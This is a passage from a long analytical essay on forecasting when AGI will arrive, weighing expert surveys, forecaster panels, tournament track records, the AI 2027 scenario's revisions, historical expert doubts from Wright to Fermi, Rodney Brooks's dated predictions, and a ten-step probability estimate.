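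"A wide range" is a lower bar than "virtually any", and 103 people is a small sample, so these figures don't give a date for AGI as defined here. Of the same respondents, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought that AGI already existed or would exist within five years. At least 18% must therefore have held both views, which means they thought the breakthrough had already happened or was close.

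### What a panel of forecasters expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, runs a standing panel of AI specialists, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026, when the panel considered AGI.

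The institute required a commercially available system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. Running it could cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system existed. They then said when they expected this, assuming it happened.

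The median expert put the probability of it happening this century at 80%. If it did happen, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 80% accounts for the 20% chance that nothing of the kind happens this century and gives an ordinary forecast.

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
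| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The panel's overall chance of AGI reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, so people who quote "2050" as the panel's date overstate its confidence. The chance by 2076 must be between 60% and 80%, and is about 66% if the last 20 points are spread evenly over the years after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

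These products are only approximate, because the panellist with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other.

| Panellist | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 67% |
| B | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the panellists' overall forecasts is 20%. Multiplying the medians would give the exact answer if ranking panellists by how sure they were of AGI put them in the same order as ranking them by how soon they expected it. A real panel probably comes close to this, but the institute would have to multiply each person's answers separately to know.

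The panel's event also differs from AGI as defined here, mostly in ways that would make it happen later. The system must match better-than-typical professionals and be on sale, and more than half the panel must agree that it qualifies. Agreement could take years, given that a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI had arrived in October 2026 and most did not. The panel's cost limit could make its event happen earlier, because a system that costs five times as much as human labour would meet the panel's definition but not the one used here. This difference may not matter for long, since a fivefold saving would take about four years if the price of a calculation fell at its average rate from 1956 to 2020.

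Portfolio notes that the panel's median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, and 2050 sounds late compared with their talk of the next few years. But a forecast of roughly 66% by 2076 is still more than twice her own estimate and 66 times the threshold for a negligible probability. Anyone who cites the panel to temper the companies' predictions therefore can't also use it to dismiss AGI within a lifetime.

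Crowd forecasts have moved earlier too. Metaculus, a website where members of the public post and revise forecasts, has questions on when "weak" and "strong" forms of AGI will arrive. Each question counts AGI as having arrived when a system passes a detailed list of tests. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait fell from fifty years to five, counting from 2025, even for criteria that include robotics. A system could pass all the tests and still be unable to do much of an accountant's job, so a Metaculus date is best read as an early bound on when AGI will arrive.

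### Forecasts of AI that were too cautious

How much any of these forecasts should change her view depends on how accurate similar forecasts have been. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known.

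Four of them concerned AI: scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), academic knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
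| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI progress surprised both the experts and the superforecasters, but it surprised the superforecasters more. Applying the odds rule to the two groups, instead of to two hypotheses, shows how much this favours the experts. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between about two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplied together, the four ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But multiplying them counts one improvement several times, because better language models lay behind all four results. Treated as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

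Across all 38 questions, the experts had no such advantage. When they forecast within their own fields, their accuracy was nearly identical to the superforecasters'. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The climate questions help explain how both findings can be true. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on these questions as well as on AI, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about green technology. The AI experts' better score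 on four questions might therefore reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to suit their field, so that score alone may not justify adopting their dates.

The typical participant also failed to beat two crude rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Group medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals. There was weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule, but not that they beat the trend rule. She should therefore compare her estimate with the median of a large group and give less weight to any one forecaster, however eminent.

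Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. In the spring of 2026 the institute's panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the round had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The 2023 survey's 27-year forecast for a problem like the Riemann Hypothesis underestimated AI by more.

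Superforecasters seem to have learned from these surprises. In 2022 they were more sceptical about AI than the experts were. By 2026 those on the institute's panel gave a slightly earlier year for AGI than the experts did, and they expected 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while the experts expected it in 2030. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

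### Forecasts of AI that were too bold

Older forecasts, by contrast, tended to expect AI too soon. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* notes that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that artificial intelligence would soon replace all human labour, which has still not happened more than sixty years later. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, cites an Open Philanthropy study which found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate the hype in that period's famous predictions.

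Simon's mistake is good evidence that an expert can be confident and badly wrong about AI. It is weaker evidence that today's researchers promise too much or that their dates need a large discount, because the field's failures changed how researchers talk. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how AI researchers got a bad reputation for futuristic promises, lived through the slumps known as "AI winters", and came to prefer rigorous present results to predictions. People who have learned to avoid one error can overcorrect, and forecasters in the surveys since 2016 and the 2022 tournament seem to have been too careful.

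Another objection is that expertise doesn't improve AI forecasts at all. In an article on Breezy Scroll, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University says that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record". The article adds that research from 2012 found experts' long-term predictions no more accurate than the public's. This appears to be Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of dated AI predictions. A study done in 2012 could check only predictions whose dates had already passed, which excludes any for 2040. Its finding is still a good reason not to treat an AI researcher's prediction as evidence in itself. But if experts are no better than anyone else, their forecasts give her little reason to raise or lower her own estimate, so she returns to 29%.

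The boldest recent forecast to attract wide attention is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and rapidly build far more capable successors. Many readers took the title as a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, explained that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this "intelligence explosion" had already slipped to 2028, and that others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning about a one-in-five chance that events go at least that fast.

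By the end of the year, the scenario looked too fast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Kokotajlo said things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

The group then changed direction, and in April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The forecasters' reasons included METR's new set of tasks, results from new models and a shorter estimated doubling time for time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate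 of the 80% time horizon such a coder would need from three years to one.

In August the same group shortened its forecasts slightly. In November Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put only a 50% chance on that milestone arriving before 2029. The change followed METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which indicated that events were ahead of the scenario. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

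Within about a year, the same scenario went from behind schedule to ahead of it. The group deserves credit for publishing revisions in both directions, but forecasts that shift by a year or two after a few months of data can't be very reliable about the year. The exact year matters little for a 2076 deadline. If the group is right about the mechanism, AGI arrives decades earlier, whether the decisive step comes in 2027 or 2032. If 2028 begins without anything like a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has deliberately slowed the work, she should trust the group less.

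### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Differences between people who answer a survey and people who don't may skew its forecasts. For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. People who think often about AGI may be more likely to respond, and they may also expect it sooner. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This eases the concern about differences in career or background, but nobody can compare the AGI forecasts of people who replied with those of people who didn't.

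Another gap in the sample probably makes the dates later. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are likely to be under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts samples. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could drive explosive growth. Company researchers are worth listening to because they see unreleased systems, but they also chose to work where people expect AGI soon. Karnofsky compares relying on AI researchers for these dates to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI researchers have some of the relevant knowledge, but forecasting is a separate skill.

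The tournament's participants were also an unusual mix. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may therefore be unusually interested in strange questions about the future.

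Some respondents may not take their answers very seriously. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes researchers who say, when asked, that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, but who seem to live as before. Karnofsky also sees signs that AI researchers have not thought hard about the matter, such as a 56-year difference between their forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same event.

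Estimates of very small probabilities are especially sensitive to the answer format. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who gave the risk of human extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", produced estimates six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. An institute employee said everyone was surprised by the size of the effect, but expected it to be weaker among experts and superforecasters. The same thing could easily happen with AGI forecasts. A person who says "one in a million" may mean only "very unlikely", and might have said 1% on a form that used percentages.

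Forecasters also rely on some of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The AI Futures Project's main method for forecasting when an automated coder would arrive was based on METR's time horizons, and the Forecasting Research Institute showed its panel METR's chart of them. If METR's tasks overstate AI systems' abilities, they may have made both forecasts too early. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They have begun to use other measures, such as how much AI speeds up software engineers.

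For this reason, Sarma and colleagues go too far when they treat surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as "independent" methods whose agreement strengthens the signal. Their report also needs checking because language models drafted most of it, though human researchers directed the work, revised it and checked facts. The survey dates it gives match those in Grace and colleagues' paper, but it treats the full-automation question as one about deployment, which does not fit the survey's wording.

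Nobody has a track record on fifty-year forecasts, so there is no best forecaster to trust. One commenter on the tournament noted that the superforecasters had earned their title on questions that resolved within two years. The institute looked for a link between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. It did not run that test on AGI dates, but the same problem applies to them. Predicting next year's test scores mostly requires a sense of how fast a trend is moving, whereas predicting AGI by 2076 depends on whether the trend leads to AGI at all. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

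The forecasts still deserve some weight, but she can't treat each one as new evidence and multiply it in, because her likelihood ratio already includes most of what the panellists know. A weighted average is safer. If she gives the panel's 66% a quarter of the weight and her own 29% the rest, she gets 38%. With equal weights she gets about 48%. I would not give the panel much more than half the weight, because its figure for 2076 relies on a product of medians and a guess about the years after 2065, and it is for a somewhat different event.

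By the same calculation, the sceptic who reached about 4.6% after counting seventy years of failure would rise to about 11% if he gave the panel a tenth of the weight. A sceptic who starts at 0.5% can stay below 1% only by giving the panel a weight of less than about 0.8%, which amounts to being more than 99% sure that its forecast deserves no attention. The flaws in these surveys and panels are good reasons for a low weight, but they fall far short of justifying one that low, particularly because most of the errors that could be checked since 2022 came from expecting progress to be slower than it was.

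## When experts said never, or fifty years

Sceptics about AGI often quote a single authority instead of a panel's median forecast, usually someone who has spent a career building AI systems and says that AGI will not come in their lifetime. Believers reply with stories of eminent people who said the same about aeroplanes and atomic energy shortly before both arrived. The stories are mostly true, but their wording has changed in the retelling. A forecaster needs to know what the experts predicted and why before she can learn from their mistakes.

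### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

In August 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright left the coast of North Carolina after a bad summer with their second glider. *Not Within a Thousand Years*, from the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, describes two faults the brothers couldn't explain: the glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and its nose sometimes swung the opposite way when Wilbur tried to turn.

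Wilbur's gloomy prediction survives in three versions, all of them later recollections. In his own account, reproduced in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he predicted that men would fly one day but that "it would not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered him saying "not within a thousand years", and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission prints both versions. The third version, "fifty years", comes from a confession that Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* gives without a source and Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* dates to 1908. The differences matter because "a thousand years" would dismiss the idea of flight, while "our lifetime" turned out to mean less than eleven more years for Wilbur, who died in 1912, and 46 for Orville.

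The Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Their main obstacle had been faulty figures in other people's tables of lift, which they had used to design their gliders. *The Beginning of Human Flight* describes how they built a small wind tunnel later in 1901, tested more than a hundred wing surfaces over the winter and drew up their own tables. Wilbur was right that their methods were failing, but he could not have known how long it would take to find out why.

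In the 1908 confession Wilbur Wright adds that he has distrusted himself ever since and "avoided all predictions". That wasn't quite true, because on 1 January of that year, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he defended his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Twelve days later the French aviator Henri Farman won a prize for a circular flight of more than a kilometre. Farman's flight was short by the Wrights' standards, so Wilbur could still have argued that his rivals had not solved the problem.

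In September 1933, The Times reported that Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, had told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". He gave no date. He was describing experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms. A hit could release more energy than the particle had carried, but nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they produced. He was not talking about nuclear fission, as many retellings claim, because nobody discovered it until the end of 1938. He was right about the experiments, but he did not foresee a reaction in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech, thought it too confident, and came up with the idea of a chain reaction that autumn. Enrico Fermi's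 team produced one in Chicago nine years later.

Fermi had been doubtful too. Early in 1939, just after physicists learned that uranium atoms could split, he told Szilard and Isidor Rabi that there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release neutrons and so allow a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. As Szilard told the story many years later, Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

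Later retellings describe Fermi as 90% sure that a chain reaction was impossible, which restates his 10% estimate but makes him sound more dismissive than he was. If something with a forecast chance of 10% happens, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, because about one in ten such forecasts should come true. The mistake was to call 10% "remote", which suggests that people can ignore it. Fermi's figure is close to the 12% chance of AGI by 2076 in Davidson's model. His doubt also depended on whether splitting uranium releases neutrons, which he could check. In March two groups at Columbia University, one of them his own, measured this and found that it does.

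### Why two years can feel like fifty

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky used these cases to argue that an expert's "fifty years" carries very little information. He thinks people who say it are mostly reporting that they can't see how to build the thing. They would feel the same whether the missing idea was fifty years away or two. Only people who have worked out how to build it feel differently, as Fermi did well before his reactor ran.

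Yudkowsky adds that the date depends on the people who know most, so a specialist outside the leading group can be years behind without realising it. The Wright brothers, for example, gave their first official public flights in 1908, more than four years after they first flew. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird* quotes Orville as saying that scarcely anyone believed in flight until he had seen it for himself. Researchers also tend to judge a problem's difficulty by how hard it is with today's tools. Yudkowsky asked how far back one would have to go for a single graduate student to match in a week everything the field could do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five years.

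Yudkowsky also describes a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, puzzles in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, and said that programs then scoring 50–60% would not reach 80 or 90%. Within months a paper reported scores of up to 70%, so the prediction still held but looked less safe. Yudkowsky objects that anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should have plenty of easier two-year predictions ready.

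In terms of the odds rule, he claims that an expert saying "fifty years" has a likelihood ratio close to 1. He doesn't claim that it is a sign of imminent success, since people were saying it sixty years earlier too, and some of them were right. Suppose that 95% of leading experts would call AGI very distant if it doesn't arrive by 2076, and that 80% would say the same if it does. Hearing one of them say so then has a ratio of 80/95, or 0.84, which lowers an estimate of 29% to 26%. To bring 29% below 1%, the statement would have to be more than forty times as probable without AGI as with it, so at most about one expert in forty could make Wilbur's mistake if AGI does arrive.

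The argument applies to doubt that comes from not seeing a path, and is much weaker against an expert who has measured something. It is also less relevant now than in 2017, because leading researchers no longer agree that AGI is far off. And it doesn't support the claim that AGI is two years away, since someone can be sure of having found the path and still be wrong.

### What the famous cases leave out

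People who tell these stories choose them knowing how the predictions turned out. Business Jet Traveler's article is openly a list of bad predictions, and it puts Wilbur Wright's next to a prediction in a 1903 New York Times editorial that flying machines would take between one and ten million years to develop. An editor could fill such a list whether experts who say "not for fifty years" are wrong half the time or once in a thousand times.

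Fusion power would never make the list. The first full-scale hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that people could release energy by fusing atoms, and Brooks notes that engineers have run sustained projects to build a practical fusion reactor since the 1950s. They still have no commercial power station. A physicist who said in 1955 that fusion power was more than fifty years away would have been right, but nobody collects correct predictions of that kind.

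Flying cars have also stayed distant. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls a 2022 forecast that electric air taxis would earn $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025. They earned nothing from flights that year, and they aren't flying cars in the old sense anyway, because they can't drive on a road.

Fusion and flying cars aren't a fair sample either, since they come to mind because they failed to arrive. A fair sample would start from predictions gathered without knowing the outcomes, such as every dated statement about future inventions in a few engineering journals between 1900 and 1960. It would include doubts about machines that nobody ever built, and it would count each technology once, because ten physicists repeating Rutherford's argument provide only one test of it. It would also need a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as arrival. The forecaster could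 then calculate how often a technology arrived within fifty years of a leading expert saying it wouldn't.

Without that count, she can't say whether expert doubt fails often or rarely. But the anecdotes show that it sometimes fails, which limits how low a forecast can go on an expert's word alone. Laplace's rule, which errs on the side of expecting surprises, gives a 1% chance that the next such prediction will be wrong even after 98 correct ones in a row, and the real record includes failures such as Wilbur Wright's.

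### From "never" to "five to twenty years"

Similar problems affect the best-known expressions of doubt about AI. In his 2016 poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Etzioni combined those who chose "more than 25 years" with those who chose "never", and concluded that 92.5% considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied that "more than 25 years" doesn't mean beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that the poll had not asked whether the fellows were worried. Only the fellows who chose "never" ruled out superintelligence by 2076, and the poll gave them no way to say how sure they were.

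In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was talking about what deserved attention at the time, but people repeat the comparison as though it were a forecast. Read that way, it assumes without evidence that AGI is as far off as a crowded Mars. Mars would also fill up slowly and in full view, whereas researchers can find a missing idea in a single winter, as the Wrights did.

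Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make deep learning possible, had been a milder doubter. In May 2023 he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. His new estimate, given without much confidence, was five to twenty years. His change of mind is some evidence that progress surprised a person who understood the methods well. But even his old view was far from a dismissal, since thirty to fifty years from 2023 is 2053 to 2073, before the end of 2076.

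### Brooks's dated predictions

Unlike most doubters, Brooks has put dates on his predictions and checked them. He published about forty on 1 January 2018, covering cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and has scored them every year since. Some give a year by which something will happen, and more give the earliest year it could happen. He labelled a few "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 1 January 2050, just after his 95th birthday. The fixed date avoids the vagueness that spoiled Wilbur's version.

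He judged difficulty by how much of a technology already existed. Electric cars were easy by this standard, because manufacturers had a century of practice with brakes, seats and steering. The Hyperloop was hard, because nobody had built anything close to it. If nobody had demonstrated a technology in the laboratory, he considered it "a long, long way off", even if the physics allowed it. This rule works well for fusion power and the Hyperloop, but it would have failed in 1939, when nobody had demonstrated a nuclear chain reaction and the first was less than four years away.

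His cautious predictions about robots have held up very well, and some were not cautious enough. He said that nobody would demonstrate a robot that could find its way around almost any American home until at least 2026, or one that could carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door until at least 2025. By January 2026 he knew of no demonstration of either, and no home robot of the kind he meant could get up or down even one step.

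He also did much better on cars than the industry's executives. He lists twenty of their predictions about self-driving cars as they stood in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true. Some readers thought he was far too pessimistic when he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, but the electric share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

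Robot taxis are harder to score. Brooks predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of stopping points before 2032. He admits that Waymo's service in San Francisco looks and feels like one, eight years early, but he doesn't count his prediction as wrong, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck and the cars don't always stop where the passenger wants. He uses the label "hemming and hawing" for things that look like the promised technology but depend on hidden human help. He has a point, since Waymo's cars blocked junctions across the city during a power cut in December 2025, and the company blamed a backlog of requests for human confirmation. But the original prediction did not mention remote help, and a passenger who sees an empty driver's seat would mark it wrong. People could have the same argument about AGI if a system did an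 accountant's job with an engineer on call.

His predictions about AI software have a more mixed record. He expected that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over, and that a new "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work researchers had already published. LeCun objected in the comments that the general idea of deep learning was not going away. Brooks agreed, and explained that he meant the hype would burst and move on to something different. The blog New Savanna (2022) quotes his later summary, which said the new thing would replace deep learning as the hot topic in AI.

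Brooks now says that language models were the next big thing, though he admits he had no idea they would be. The date fits his forecast, and so does the detail about published work, since the key paper appeared in June 2017. But he describes these models as deep networks with many more layers. He was right about when a new wave would come but wrong that it would leave deep learning behind, since excitement moved from one use of deep learning to a much larger one. In 2018 he also expected separate solutions to separate problems "for a long, long time to come". That now looks like his weakest forecast about software, since a single model can prove theorems, write programs and learn unfamiliar games.

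In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he scored seven more before their dates had arrived. That left nineteen open, five of them labelled "not in my lifetime".

His scoring is honest but favours caution. Only an early arrival can refute a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. He now considers his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark both as "not wrong". Someone who predicted "not before 2100" for every invention would also score well for decades. Giving a probability for each date would fix this, because forecasters would lose marks for being too late as well as too early.

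The list also leaves out whatever he chose not to predict, so even a public record of dated forecasts is selective. He says he was very surprised by how often SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket now flies. It had launched 582 times in total by the end of 2025, up from 46 eight years earlier. He had made no prediction about it, so it doesn't affect his score. To his credit, he also tells readers that he nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but sensibly left it out because he knew too little about the subject.

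None of Rodney Brooks's predictions concerns AGI as defined here. The closest is about a robot that understands its own existence, or understands people as a six-year-old does, which he labelled "not in my lifetime". In 2018 he also wrote that the field was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, but admitted he had made the percentage up.

Suppose the forecaster trusts Brooks completely anyway and rules out AGI before 2050. That leaves 27 of her fifty years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 93 years of failure by 2050, Davidson's formula gives 27/419, so her starting estimate falls from 12% to about 6%. That is still about six times the threshold for a negligible probability.

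### How to test an expert's doubt

An expert's doubt is most useful to a forecaster when it names an obstacle, says what would remove it, and gives a number.

| Doubt | Obstacle | What would remove it | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Far less lift than calculated | Not stated | No probability, only a long wait |
| Rutherford, 1933 | Nearly all the particles miss | Not stated | None |
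| Fermi, 1939 | Splitting uranium might release no neutrons | A measurement that finds neutrons | 10% |
| Ng, 2015 | None | Not stated | None |
| AAAI fellows, 2016 | The poll did not ask | The poll did not ask | A choice of broad periods |
| Brooks on conversational AI, 2026 | Language models have no lasting memory | A memory for past events, and probably continuous updating | None |

Fermi's doubt is the only one in the table with all three, and his colleagues could check it within weeks. Wilbur's obstacle was real, but he didn't know what would remove it, so he had no basis for a date. He had once reasoned better about whether flight was possible. Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears* reproduces a 1909 deposition in which he recalled that people used flight as the standard of impossibility, while he and Orville were encouraged by the thousands of very different animals that fly.

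Brooks's doubt about memory is more useful to the forecaster than his 1% estimate. He thinks a conversational system needs to remember past events, and probably to keep updating its model, before it can follow a person's life over time. An AI that replaced an accountant would need much the same ability, so this obstacle bears directly on AGI. If a company builds a system that reliably remembers in November what a client said in March, she can drop most of this doubt. If ten years of serious work pass and the best systems still can't do it in 2036, she should take the doubt more seriously than she does now.

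She would still need a probability from him. "Not before 2050" could mean he gives an earlier arrival a 20% chance or a 0.1% chance, and these would affect her estimate very differently. Rabi got his number by asking Fermi what he meant by "remote".

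## Multiplying required steps to reach a probability below one per cent

Unlike most sceptics of AGI, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a probability for each required step. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they multiplied ten such estimates to get 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer was an AI director at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had won prizes in forecasting competitions. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a probability of between about 10% and 45%.

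### Ten steps to 0.4%

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and to require machines already deployed at scale, and called it "transformative AGI". They set the cost limit at $25 an hour, which is more than about 90% of the world's workers earn. This limit covers computation, a robot body if the job needs one, and a share of training costs. An AI as intelligent as a person that advised governments and wrote best-selling books would not count if it was too expensive to run widely.

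Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in quantity | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 99% |
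| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The lowest factor is for running AGI cheaply. They estimated that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second. In 2023 NVIDIA's H100 chip could do about 10^15 useful calculations a second for perhaps $2.50 an hour, so matching a brain would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They thought this cost had to fall about a hundred-thousandfold. They expected better chips to cut it only ten- to a hundredfold, so AGI would also have to need far less computation than a brain. They didn't know how much it would need, so they gave equal probability to ten possibilities, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain's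 computation or less to a hundred thousand times as much or more.

The 16% is the share of combinations that cost less than $25 an hour. On the figures in their table, roughly another ten percentage points are combinations that cost exactly $25, which they count as failures. Raising the limit to $30 would increase the factor to about 25%.

The 40% for fast learning comes from how long people take to learn a profession. An AI cook that improves its recipe after each soufflé can't bake a hundred much faster than a person can. If AI learned at the human pace, a system invented in the late 2030s would still be in training in 2043. To avoid the wait, researchers would need realistic simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies that learn in parallel and share the results. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that these methods could cover nearly every job in time.

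"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a 46% chance that the world will build enough chips and power stations for AI to do about a tenth of the world's work. The paper considers seven possible requirements, ranging from fewer than 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) to more than a billion, each with a matching number of power stations. In 2022, factories made roughly two million wafers a year for the most advanced chips. The paper estimates that the world would almost certainly meet the lowest requirements and almost certainly miss the highest. The 46% is the average chance across all seven, weighted equally.

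### When multiplying is valid

The probability that several things all happen is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The probabilities can be multiplied whether or not the events affect each other, as long as each later probability is estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Some readers objected that only independent probabilities can be multiplied, but that restriction applies only when each probability is estimated without regard to the other steps.

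Suppose the battery engineer needs approval from ten regulators, each of whom approves half of all designs. The regulators all look at much the same safety tests, so a design that has satisfied every previous regulator has, say, a 90% chance with the next. Her chance of getting all ten approvals is then 0.5 × 0.9^9, or 19%. That is about two hundred times the 0.1% she would get by multiplying ten halves.

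### The multiple-stage fallacy

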